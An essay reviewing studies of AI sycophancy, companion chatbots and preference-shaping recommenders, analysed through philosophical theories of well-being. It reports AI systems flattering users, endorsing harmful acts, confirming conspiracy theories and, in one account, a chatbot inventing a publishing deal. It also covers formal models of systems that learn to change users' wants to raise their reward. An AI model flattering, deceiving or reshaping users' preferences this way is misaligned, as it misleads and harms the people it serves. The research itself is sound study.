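The danger with an AI assistant is more that people will approve of a bad answer than that they will take too much of something. Researchers call an assistant's excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is. Across 11 models, AI answers endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than human answers did.

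On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's conduct 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was 48 per cent higher, which appears to mean percentage points, since the charts label it as a difference from the human rate. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these writers had, but the models sided with 51 per cent of them. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts in a third set, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature on to some work.

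Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most outsiders had thought they were wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with an assistant that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

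Approving replies made people more convinced that they were right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the two tests with imagined disputes and by 25 per cent in the live chats about real ones. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends fell by 28, 21 and 10 per cent respectively. The live chats were the most realistic test and produced the smallest effects, about one point on a seven-point scale for conviction and half a point for willingness to make amends. When asked to write to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approving ones.

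People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the assistant more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like made no difference to how they judged the quarrel. People who were told that the reply came from an AI trusted it less but were influenced just as much.

This may be a case of a system giving people what they prefer and leaving them worse off, but a person can become less interested in apologising without being any worse off. The assistant in the live chats heard only one side of each quarrel, so some of the apologies it discouraged may not have been owed. Where an apology was owed, part of the harm falls on the other person. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship or virtue as a good can say that the user is harmed too, whereas a hedonist would have to see how the friendship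 turned out.

These experiments also compared approval only with disapproval, because people tended to read neutral replies as approving. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their studies, 1,099 people discussed a conflict, and those with the flattering assistant blamed the other person no more than those with the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism caused some of the difference in the earlier experiments.

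Shaoshuai Meng, a researcher at Peking University, raised a different objection to Cheng's study in a letter to *Science*. Meng doubted that strangers' judgments are the right standard, because people flatter one another in ordinary life, and warned that a less flattering assistant might also seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human standard is right, since users treat one assistant as adviser, editor and neutral outsider at once. They report similar results when they used paid online workers as the standard instead, but say it is an open question whether a user's close friends would have been more or less flattering. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the exchange in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

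Whether an assistant that sides with its users leaves them worse off depends partly on whom they would otherwise have asked. If a man would have taken his quarrel to a friend who always agrees with him, the assistant has changed little. But he has lost useful criticism if he would have asked his sister, who tells him when he is wrong.

### What users reward

In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval too much influence in training an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In an account published the following month, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users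 who tried it before the full release seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

Ratings of real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could lead users to believe false things, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them, then came back for the next instruction. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

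In a separate set of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this sort received a thumbs up more often than average. This does not prove that users preferred the risky part of an answer, because nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful one. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret. Some of these users had sent a message that the assistant wrote and then complained that "it wasn't me". But ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory that the assistant had confirmed.

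So a rating can reflect a harm only if the user notices it before the conversation ends. When the harm is a false belief, part of the harm is that the user doesn't realize the belief is false.

Developers don't usually train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is trained to score answers the way people would, in this case for being helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. This selection didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common. That is better than one might expect from the ratings, but a preference model that protected users would have made such answers rarer.

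People also choose flattery when they have tried the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then say which they would most like to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 per cent. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. On a desire theory, their choice may not be a mistake, because some people who ask for advice mainly want to be understood.

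### Weeks of talking to a chatbot

A single conversation may matter little among the other influences on a person's life. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes, either about a problem with health, work or relationships or, in the control group, about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 62 per cent of those with the most serious problems. The advice was nearly always safe, but it left people no better off in the long run than talking about hobbies did. Talking about their problems temporarily lowered their well-being.

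A lack of benefit is disappointing, but it isn't harm. If people acted on the advice and felt the same as before, a hedonist would say they gained no more than they would have from a chat about gardening. A desire theorist would ask whether they had solved the problem they wanted help with.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer trial with 1,364 people. Some had no assistant, and the rest held twelve conversations over three weeks with one that was flattering, neutral or challenging. The conversations covered topics where approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. At the end, the flattering assistant's users were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among the neutral assistant's users. They spent as much time with others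 as before, and how people felt in general did not differ between assistants.

The drop in satisfaction is small and was an exploratory result, so it needs replicating. If it is real, the assistant may have made people less satisfied with good friendships by making them seem like hard work, or some people may have noticed for the first time that their friends don't listen. Ibrahim and colleagues favour the first explanation because the drop accompanied a narrowing gap between how well people felt understood by the assistant and by other people.

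In another trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for the split between wanting and liking that researchers first found in rats. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship.

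At the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. An assistant chosen based on first impressions would therefore be warmer than people would want after a month. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and faster with the warmer versions. About 23 per cent of participants became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person followed this pattern. When the warm version also discussed personal and emotional matters, the estimate was one more for every 11 people.

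The parallel with addiction is suggestive but loose. In addiction research, wanting is an urge that a cue sets off. This study measured how sad people felt when a conversation ended, and much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot for good. People can be sad to leave a job they have come to enjoy less without craving it. The most common pattern, at 45 per cent, was for liking and attachment to rise together.

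Using the warm versions for a month made no detectable difference to people's loneliness, anxiety, depression or general well-being, compared with using the cold ones. People who talked about their emotions ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who talked about politics. This is probably because the political conversations did people some good, but the evidence for that is a comparison with a separate group that the researchers had not assigned at random.

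Other studies of regular use have also found little effect on well-being. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either used a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes on most days for three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, and the chatbot users reported a stronger desire for contact with others in the first two weeks. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people five daily conversations about relationships and found that growing closeness to the assistant depended more on repeated use than on whether it remembered anything about the user. Personalisation may therefore matter less than one would expect, at least in the first week.

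*Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed people who already used companion chatbots, makes the most worrying claim. Its full title states that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. But among participants who kept using their chatbots, the direct link between companionship and later well-being was close to zero and not significant. The study did not assign companions at random, so people who were already withdrawing from others may have relied on them most.

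The trials provide little evidence that using a chatbot for a few weeks makes the average adult unhappy. They give more support to a milder concern, that people value and return to conversations that do them no good afterwards. The trials also excluded or safeguarded the people at greatest risk, for good ethical reasons, and catastrophic harm to one person would barely change an average over a thousand fairly healthy adults.

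### Which theory each measure fits

Researchers in these studies often use "well-being" for whatever their survey measures. Someone who holds a particular theory of well-being should give some of the measures more weight than others:

| Measure | Theory it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A thumbs up, or choosing one assistant over another | Present desire theory | The person has not yet lived with the result |
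| The payment people would want for giving up an app | Choice as the authority | The price may include the cost of leaving alone |
| Time limits that people set for themselves | Reflective endorsement | People may set them out of guilt or to please a researcher |
| Mood and reported happiness | Hedonism | A few answers stand in for weeks of experience |
| Life satisfaction | Global desire theory | Answers move when people's standards do |
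| Willingness to apologise, satisfaction with friends | Objective-list theory | An intention to apologise is not a mended friendship |

This explains some of the apparent conflict in the evidence. A defender of choice can accept every result in the 2020 experiment and still think social media is an enormous benefit, because the surplus is large and the loss from overuse is small. A hedonist will give more weight to the deactivation trials and conclude that the platforms do slight harm or none. Someone who thinks wants should be judged on reflection has the best evidence of a problem, since so many people set limits on themselves and kept them.

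The summative desire theory is not in the table because nobody has tried to measure well-being as the theory defines it. A researcher would need to list a person's wants, weigh them, and find out which were satisfied. Desire theorists have to rely on life satisfaction or choices instead, and many of them think both can be misleading.

The studies provide even less evidence about a person's life as a whole. The 2020 experiment followed people for about fifteen weeks, and the chatbot trials lasted a month at most. Longer studies would help, but they would bring back the problem that people may rate their lives against what they are used to.

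An objective-list theorist would also want to know what people did with the 56 minutes. Teaching a child to swim and watching television could leave someone equally cheerful and able to concentrate. The woman whose assistant wrote her novel is a harder case. She might be in a good mood all week, give the book a thumbs up, and have more time for her friends. If she has missed an achievement that would have made her life better, no survey in these trials would detect it, because she likes the book and has no loss to report.

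## When the system changes what people want

All the tests so far compare what people want with what they get, and assume that their wants stay the same. Suppose that a year of watching his feed convinces the man on the sofa that only dull people care about being fresh in the morning. On a desire theory, a tired day used to lower his welfare by 10 units because it frustrated so many of his wants. If he now minds it less, so that it lowers his welfare by only 3, the same hour of video worth 6 leaves him 3 better off instead of 4 worse off. He opens the app unprompted, sets no time limit, and approves of what he watched when he looks back. Although the videos are no better than before, the feed now serves him well by every one of these measures.

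Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, intensify or narrow. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one form of this "preference laundering". Over long use, the system's own objectives become part of what the user wants, so the system looks like it is serving the user when it pursues them.

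### Arneson's pill

In a simple version of the problem, the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, has particular friends and family, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would instantly replace all these desires with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. If he took it, he would get more of what he wanted over his lifetime.

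Suppose his present life satisfies desires worth 70 units a year and frustrates desires worth 30, for a net of 40. After the pill, his desires would total only 60, with 58 satisfied and 2 frustrated, for a net of 56. A theory that simply adds up net desire satisfaction over a lifetime implies that he should take the pill. A hedonist would agree if the new life were more pleasant. An objective-list theorist could object that he would lose a marriage, his friendships and his achievements in philosophy, and get little in return.

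Rawls complained that theories of this kind turn us into "bare persons", who would give up any attachment or loyalty for a more satisfying life. It's hard to see how Arneson could love Sam and be willing to trade Sam for television on these terms.

One could reply that people are often wrong about what is good for them. But when we tell the man on the sofa that he is wrong to stay up, we usually point to something he will want anyway, such as being rested tomorrow. If Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the desires it would have given him, so he hasn't overlooked anything he will later care about.

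### The desire machine

*The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes an extreme case, a machine that performs minor neurosurgery to make you desire everything that actually happens. You then return to living in the real world. Nothing frustrates you any more, but you also have no reason to change anything, and you sink into lethargy. Unlike Nozick's experience machine, which simulates a world that fits your desires, this one changes your desires to fit the real world. Since your desires really are satisfied, a desire theorist can't object that they only seem to be.

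The paper argues that the two obvious ways to judge a change of desire both fail. If we judge it by the person's earlier desires, nearly every change looks like a mistake, because people who stop wanting something are less likely to bring it about. By that standard, children who wanted to be astronauts should never have stopped wanting it. Judging the change by their later desires instead favors whatever is easiest to satisfy. It would then be better to end up wanting to do woodworking than wanting to go to Mars, and best of all to want whatever is already happening.

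*The Desire Machine* argues against requiring new desires to fit coherently with old ones, because an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of the ones she had at five, and a person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. It proposes instead that satisfying a desire adds more to a person's well-being the more fitting the desire is, meaning the more its object deserves to be desired by that person. A desire for dog food is fitting for a dog but not for its owner. This proposal gives up the idea that a person's own desires alone determine her well-being, which brings the theory close to the hybrid theories described earlier.

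The proposal is sensible, but it needs a further condition. Suppose a woman has 50 satisfied desires with an average fit of 0.8, for a score of 40. The machine makes her want everything that happens, so it might give her 10,000 satisfied desires. If their average fit is 0.001, her score drops to 10. If it is 0.01, her score rises to 100, and the proposal implies that she should enter the machine. It implies that she should stay out only if most of the new desires have a fit of almost exactly zero, or if some of them, such as the desire for every injustice that occurs, lower her score.

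### The fox and the grapes

People often adjust their wants to their circumstances even when no automated system is involved. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences, and their standard example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the fox to challenge utilitarians who measure welfare by satisfied wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes, and a government could improve its citizens' welfare by leaving them without schools until they stopped wanting any. Elster contrasted the fox, whose wants change without his awareness, with someone who deliberately tries to want what she can have.

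A feed could produce the same effect by narrowing what people see. If it stops showing a reader long articles, and after a year she no longer misses them, it satisfies her completely.

But adaptation isn't always bad for a person. A footballer whose knee gives out at thirty may come to love coaching, and it would be odd to tell him that his new life is only second best. Unlike the fox, he doesn't have to believe anything false about what he has lost. The two may also differ in what they do if the old option comes back. If someone lowers the vine and the fox rushes to eat, he never really stopped wanting grapes, whereas the footballer might go on coaching even if a surgeon repaired his knee. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's own endorsement separates these from the fox's kind. Endorsement is a good test for a footballer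 adjusting to an injury, but it is less helpful when whatever changed the preference could have changed the endorsement too.

### Fitting the world to wants, or wants to the world

Desire theorists disagree about whether a person benefits from acquiring a new desire that is then satisfied. In 1989 the political philosopher Brian Barry argued that a desire theorist can favour satisfying the wants people actually have and be neutral about giving them new wants and satisfying those. On this view, changing people's wants to fit the world does not benefit them. Arneson should therefore refuse the pill, because it would take away everything he cares about and give him nothing he now wants. Theorists who simply count satisfied desires include the new ones, so they have to recommend the pill.

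Barry's version also gives a better answer to a question from the philosopher Christoph Fehige. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. It's hard to believe we have done her a favour.

But new wants seem to matter once people have them. If Kate now longs for the tree to be red, someone who scrapes off the paint makes things worse for her, just as he would by frustrating any other wish. It is then hard to explain why we didn't benefit her by giving her the wish and satisfying it. Fehige's solution is that frustrated desires are bad for people but satisfied ones add nothing, so Kate ends up no better off than before she had the wish. But this implies that someone who got everything she ever wanted had a life no better than never being born.

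The philosopher Dale Dorsey tries a different solution. In his example, an athlete who has had mixed success in pursuing his Olympic ambitions could take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey grants that the pill would raise the athlete's well-being but denies that the athlete has any reason, even for his own sake, to take it. He says such contentment would seem "a terrible tragedy". That seems right, but it also makes it harder to believe that the pill would leave the athlete better off.

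Both views have awkward implications for recommenders. The theory that counts satisfied desires always gives a reason to make users easier to please. Barry's theory gives no such reason, but it implies that discovering and loving jazz benefits a user only if she already wanted something that jazz supplies.

### Which self should judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) put the problem in mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of an AI system has a fixed reward function, R, that scores each action. Carroll and colleagues let R depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same action may get a different score before and after θ changes.

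One of their examples is Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each one at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0, and that he visits ten times. The result depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Who scores the visits | Ten visits of conspiracy theories | What the system does |
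|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob as he is at each visit | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Converts him |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Converts him |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time resemble the second row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Assistants are usually trained on people's comparisons of answers, which is closer to the third row, because people judge an answer after it may already have influenced them.

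Judging by the earlier self has its own problems, even though it looks safest. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and if he somehow loses interest, it will try to revive it. The system can also still change people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves the earlier Derek will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a system tied to a user's past preferences will fit the user less well as the world changes.

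The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has suggested giving some weight to each of a person's past, present and future selves. For Bob, though, the earlier self's score is −1,000 and the final self's is +1,000, so the result depends on which of them gets more weight.

Making the system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which pleases people at once but makes them distrust its recommendations later. Planning further ahead can lead it to change what users want. Suppose that changing a user lowers approval by 100 units once and raises it by 1 on every later visit. A system that plans for 50 visits won't make the change, but one that plans for 200 will. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for permanent changes. If a person's average score would be higher after the change, a system that maximizes the sum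 of moment-by-moment scores will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

They also consider a cautious rule that lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if it had done nothing. This protects Bob, because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories. But it would also rule out much help, since some possible version of almost anyone would object to almost anything. Each of the eight standards they compare either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be much use.

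The numbers alone don't show whether the influence is desirable, because other stories fit them equally well. Suppose Bob hates his first swimming lesson, scoring it at −100, and loves every one after that. Most people would be glad that somebody got him into the pool. Carroll and colleagues also note that a new story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies changes in people's moral preferences, similarly concludes that developers need to know how a preference changed before they can decide whether a system should follow it.

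### Endorsement at the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and propose limits on how they may do it. One limit is that people should endorse the whole course of their interaction with the system when they look back from its end. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happens from the start of the interaction to its end at time T, including the system's actions and the person's changing beliefs and preferences. θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. D measures how dissatisfied the person is with τ, judged by those final preferences, and is high if she thinks some readily available alternative would have been better. J is the resulting score for the whole interaction, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow.

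In another of Carroll's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Suppose one assistant does as she asked for a year. She eats better but still resents some of the refusals, so D is 3. A second assistant soothes her worries about her health until she enjoys fast food without guilt, so D is 0. If ε is 2, the condition rules out the first assistant and permits the second. The desire machine would get a perfect score, because its users want everything that happened, including going to the machine.

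So endorsement at the end can't be enough when the system can produce it. Kanwal and Tran also require that the system doesn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This requirement would rule out the second assistant if it reassured Alice that fast food was harmless, but might not if the assistant simply stopped mentioning her health and sent her cheerful pictures of burgers.

A further condition limits how far the system may move people's preferences from some baseline. Suppose Alice's concern for her health would have stayed at 8 out of 10 without the assistant, but with it falls by half a point a month, to 2 after a year. The monthly gaps add up to 0.5 + 1 + … + 6 = 39, so a limit of 30 on the total would stop the assistant. But the total would also be 39 if an assistant had raised someone's concern for his health from 2 to 8 at the same rate. The limit restricts good and bad influence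 equally unless the designers choose a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be what a human tutor would achieve, and they accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone with an addiction. Choosing the baseline therefore requires some view of which changes are improvements.

### Coming to value something new

Any rule against changing what people want would be too broad, because many of the best things in people's lives began with such a change. A good teacher can make a bored twelve-year-old love chemistry, and a friend can talk a reluctant man into joining a choir that he then attends for thirty years.

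People also can't properly assess some changes beforehand. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's account of transformative experience. An experience can be transformative because it gives someone knowledge she couldn't have had before, or because it changes her values and sense of who she is. Having a child may do both. A system might correctly predict that a woman would rate her life at 8 out of 10 as a mother and 7 without children. But she would give the first rating as a person with different values, so it doesn't settle whether she should become that person.

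The philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration explains how someone can nevertheless pursue such a change sensibly. An aspiring person works towards a value she doesn't yet fully understand. Suppose a woman joins a music class because she suspects there is more to string quartets than she can hear. She doesn't love them yet but wants to, which is a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense. As she listens, she can tell whether she is starting to hear what her teacher hears, and she can give up if she isn't. Arneson's pill, by contrast, would make him want to watch television without his discovering anything good about it.

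People with aspirations can also be easier to deceive, because they depend on others to tell them how they are doing. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised his poems for months, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet the agent. The chatbot had invented all of it, and the guard printed out more than five hundred pages of the conversations and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. His wish to be a poet may have been a good one, but the chatbot encouraged it with false claims.

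Ji also uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between three ways of entering a new life. People opt for it if they face the decision as their own, convert if something overrides their judgement, and drift if they get there by inertia. Ji worries that AI systems can make drifting or converting look like opting, because the person still clicks "accept" at every step. But someone may drift into a life that turns out well or opt for one that makes her miserable, so how a change came about can help us judge whether it was her own doing, but not whether it was good for her.

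### Telling growth from manipulation

Consent beforehand is some evidence of growth, but a twelve-year-old who comes to love chemistry never asked to. False statements are good evidence of manipulation, but a system can also steer people by choosing which true things to show them. It seems more important whether the person wants the new thing because of something about the thing itself. The student can say what she finds interesting about chemistry, and would lose interest if it turned out to be nonsense. If a man would just as easily have come to want anything else that was cheap for the system to supply, he probably hasn't discovered anything.

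Researchers could look for this pattern by randomly assigning people to assistants that differ in what they can provide most easily or profitably, then measuring each person's wants at the start and a year later. If each group's wants moved towards what its assistant could provide most easily or profitably, that would suggest the assistants were changing what people want. A control group would show how much people's wants change anyway.

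The evidence so far falls well short of showing this. The 2020 phone experiment and the month-long chatbot trial both suggest that using a system changes how much people want it, but neither tested whether a system had learned to change people because that raised its score. Carroll and colleagues cite flattery by assistants and clickbait in recommenders as documented influences that fit their theory, but a person can enjoy flattery without any lasting change in what they want.

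Another useful test would be whether a new want survives some time away from the system and a full account of how it arose. Researchers could take the assistant away for two months, then show people how it had steered them and what its developer had gained, and ask whether they were glad of the change. Alice might be angry to learn that her assistant had soothed her to raise its ratings. Someone who had learned to love string quartets probably wouldn't mind learning how it happened, though her interest might also fade without the class. The test would catch ordinary manipulation better than thorough manipulation, because a person who had been through the desire machine would be delighted with the change even after reading the full account.

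## Who could supervise wants, and at what cost to freedom

A test after a year of use comes too late for anyone the system has already changed, which is a reason to check wants before satisfying them. People could check their own wants, or developers or lawmakers could do it for them. Each option raises the questions of who decides, whether the person can overrule the decision, and what evidence there is that the check works.

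### Limits that people set for themselves

The man on the sofa uses his own judgement when he sets a limit at lunchtime, but if he can remove it with one tap at eleven that night, he probably will. The European Commission, which enforces EU law on large platforms, criticised TikTok's screen-time tools as "easy to dismiss" in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026).

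Making a limit annoying to remove can discourage bad choices, but it can also harm people who have good reason to remove it. In the earlier example, the man loses 10 units the next day if he watches an hour of video, but at eleven o'clock he counts that loss as only 5. Suppose he must solve a puzzle to remove the limit, and the irritation is as bad for him as losing 5 units. He will now stay up only if the hour is worth more than 10, which is the right rule. But if the hour is worth 12, he solves the puzzle, watches, and ends up with 12 − 5 − 10 = −3. He would have ended up with 0 if he had gone to bed, and with 12 − 10 = 2 if there had been no limit.

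A delay avoids that problem. If a change to a limit takes effect only the next day, as in the 2020 phone experiment, the man decides in advance. He then allows himself the hour only if it is worth more than 10, and he has no puzzle to solve.

The evidence for limits of this kind is fairly good, since people in that experiment used their phones less and mostly kept their limits. The man can't overrule his limit at eleven, but he consented to it, so it isn't paternalism. The limit's main weakness is that it controls only how long he watches, and treats clips he despises the same as clips he loves.

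### Feeds and agents that take instructions

Brown wants users to control what their feeds show them and to understand why. Platforms could start by asking people more questions, such as whether they are there to keep up with the news, and adjusting each person's feed to the answers. A larger change would be "middleware", which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama has defended. Users would plug another organisation's feed into their social media accounts, perhaps one from a group of universities that vouches for its sources. Brown also discusses recommenders that people could talk to, and Schuster and Lazar's idea of an AI agent that would act as an "attention guardian".

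Seth Lazar and colleagues develop that last idea in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (2024). The agents they propose would find and filter content based on what people ask for in ordinary language, so they would need much less data on what people click.

Under all these proposals, the user decides and can change the decision at any time. That is a problem for the man on the sofa, who tells his agent at lunchtime to stop him at eleven, then tells it at eleven to carry on. An agent that always obeys the latest instruction will play the next video. Instructions therefore work better for changing what a feed shows than for helping someone keep to a plan, unless the agent also delays some changes until morning.

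There is little evidence yet that people would use such controls. Brown quotes Stray and colleagues' observation that many users see no value in the controls platforms already offer, but replies that the observation covers only modest controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of a certain kind. This is a fair reply, and talking to an agent may be easier than searching through settings. But people who don't use simple controls may not want to discuss their feed with an agent either.

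Explanations could help people give better instructions. Brown points out that an explanation such as "users like you engaged with this" is useless to someone who can't tell whether "like you" refers to their behaviour or their neighbourhood. Some systems produce an explanation afterwards for a model that nobody fully understands, while others use models that people can interpret from the start. Brown accepts that engineers still can't explain the most sophisticated recommenders.

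More control could also prevent discoveries like Ellie House's, so Brown suggests that a system could tell the user what pattern it has found and ask whether they want more. House would then have learned how the system had classified her and decided for herself whether to see more, although some people would rather an app didn't raise the subject.

### The burden of training an algorithm

Someone whose feed has no useful controls can still try to train it by ignoring what it shouldn't show. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead a person must look for this to be worthwhile.

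One of Shirali's examples is a man who wants calm music while he works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract him. He decides deliberately whether to accept a music app's suggestion, but impulse determines how long he then listens. The app tries to maximize his listening. Suppose he listens to six songs when it starts with the singer and three when it starts with calm music. If he accepts every suggestion, the app will keep suggesting the singer. Even when the app knows exactly what sort of listener he is, he has to reject the singer more than half the time before calm music produces more listening, because accepting the singer half the time still averages three songs per suggestion.

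Other listeners affect what he has to do, because the app starts with a guess about what sort of user he is. If enough people want calm music and would turn the singer down, the app starts with calm music, and none of them has to refuse anything. If most people are happy with the singer, the app starts with the singer, and people with unusual tastes, like him, have to refuse it to show that they are different. In Shirali's model one refusal is enough, because nobody who wants the singer ever refuses.

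Suppose that accepting the singer is worth 9 to him each time and accepting calm music is worth 10. If he always accepts the singer, T suggestions are worth 9T. If he refuses the first and gets calm music from then on, they are worth 10(T − 1). These are equal when T = 10, so refusing is worthwhile only if he looks more than ten suggestions ahead. In general:

Critical horizon = r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

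Here r(b) is the value of what the person really wants, and r(a) is the value of the tempting alternative. Shirali's users discount the future at a steady rate instead of stopping at a fixed point, but the threshold is the same. If the singer were worth only 2, the horizon would be 10/8 = 1.25, and almost anyone would refuse. The horizon is longest when the tempting content is worth nearly as much as what the person really wants.

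However, small losses add up. Over a thousand suggestions, a man who never refuses gets 9,000 units, while one who refuses once gets 9,990. Shirali says the algorithm has then aligned the user to its own objective.

Present bias makes this worse. If the man counts everything after the current suggestion at half its value, he loses 9 units now by refusing and gains only half a unit from each later suggestion. He needs 18 later suggestions to break even, so the horizon he needs rises from 10 suggestions to 19. People with strong present bias therefore find it hardest to train the algorithm, though they most need to.

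Shirali shows that a button for expressing disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the nuisance amounts to 0.5 units. Pressing the button reveals what sort of listener the man is, so he no longer has to refuse the singer outright and can accept her almost half the time. The first suggestion is then worth about 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 to him instead of nothing, and the horizon falls from 10 to 6. The app has an incentive to respond to the button, because a listener who would turn the singer down more than half the time listens longer to calm music.

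These results are mathematical. Shirali makes the task easier than it is in practice by assuming that users know how valuable each kind of content is to them and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves. Real users also have to guess what an app will infer when they skip a song.

The same difficulty arises with assistants. Shirali mentions a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even though this delays their progress. A client who wanted to be challenged would have to leave conversations that comforted her, perhaps at a time when she badly needed comfort.

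### The rules that developers write

A developer could relieve users of this burden by designing an assistant to consider their long-run interests from the start. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that technology can easily serve people's "short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests", and that it doesn't want Claude to do this. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is, and it accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models to push back politely when a request conflicts with a user's long-term goals, but to respect the user's final decision.

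Both companies therefore appeal mainly to the user's own goals or reflection, not to a list of goods. But the user usually hasn't reflected before she makes a request, so the developer's model has to guess what she would conclude. If a woman asks for a finished novel, the assistant might ask whether she had hoped to write it herself, and then write it if she says no. She can easily overrule that kind of check, but would find it much harder to resist flattery she hasn't noticed.

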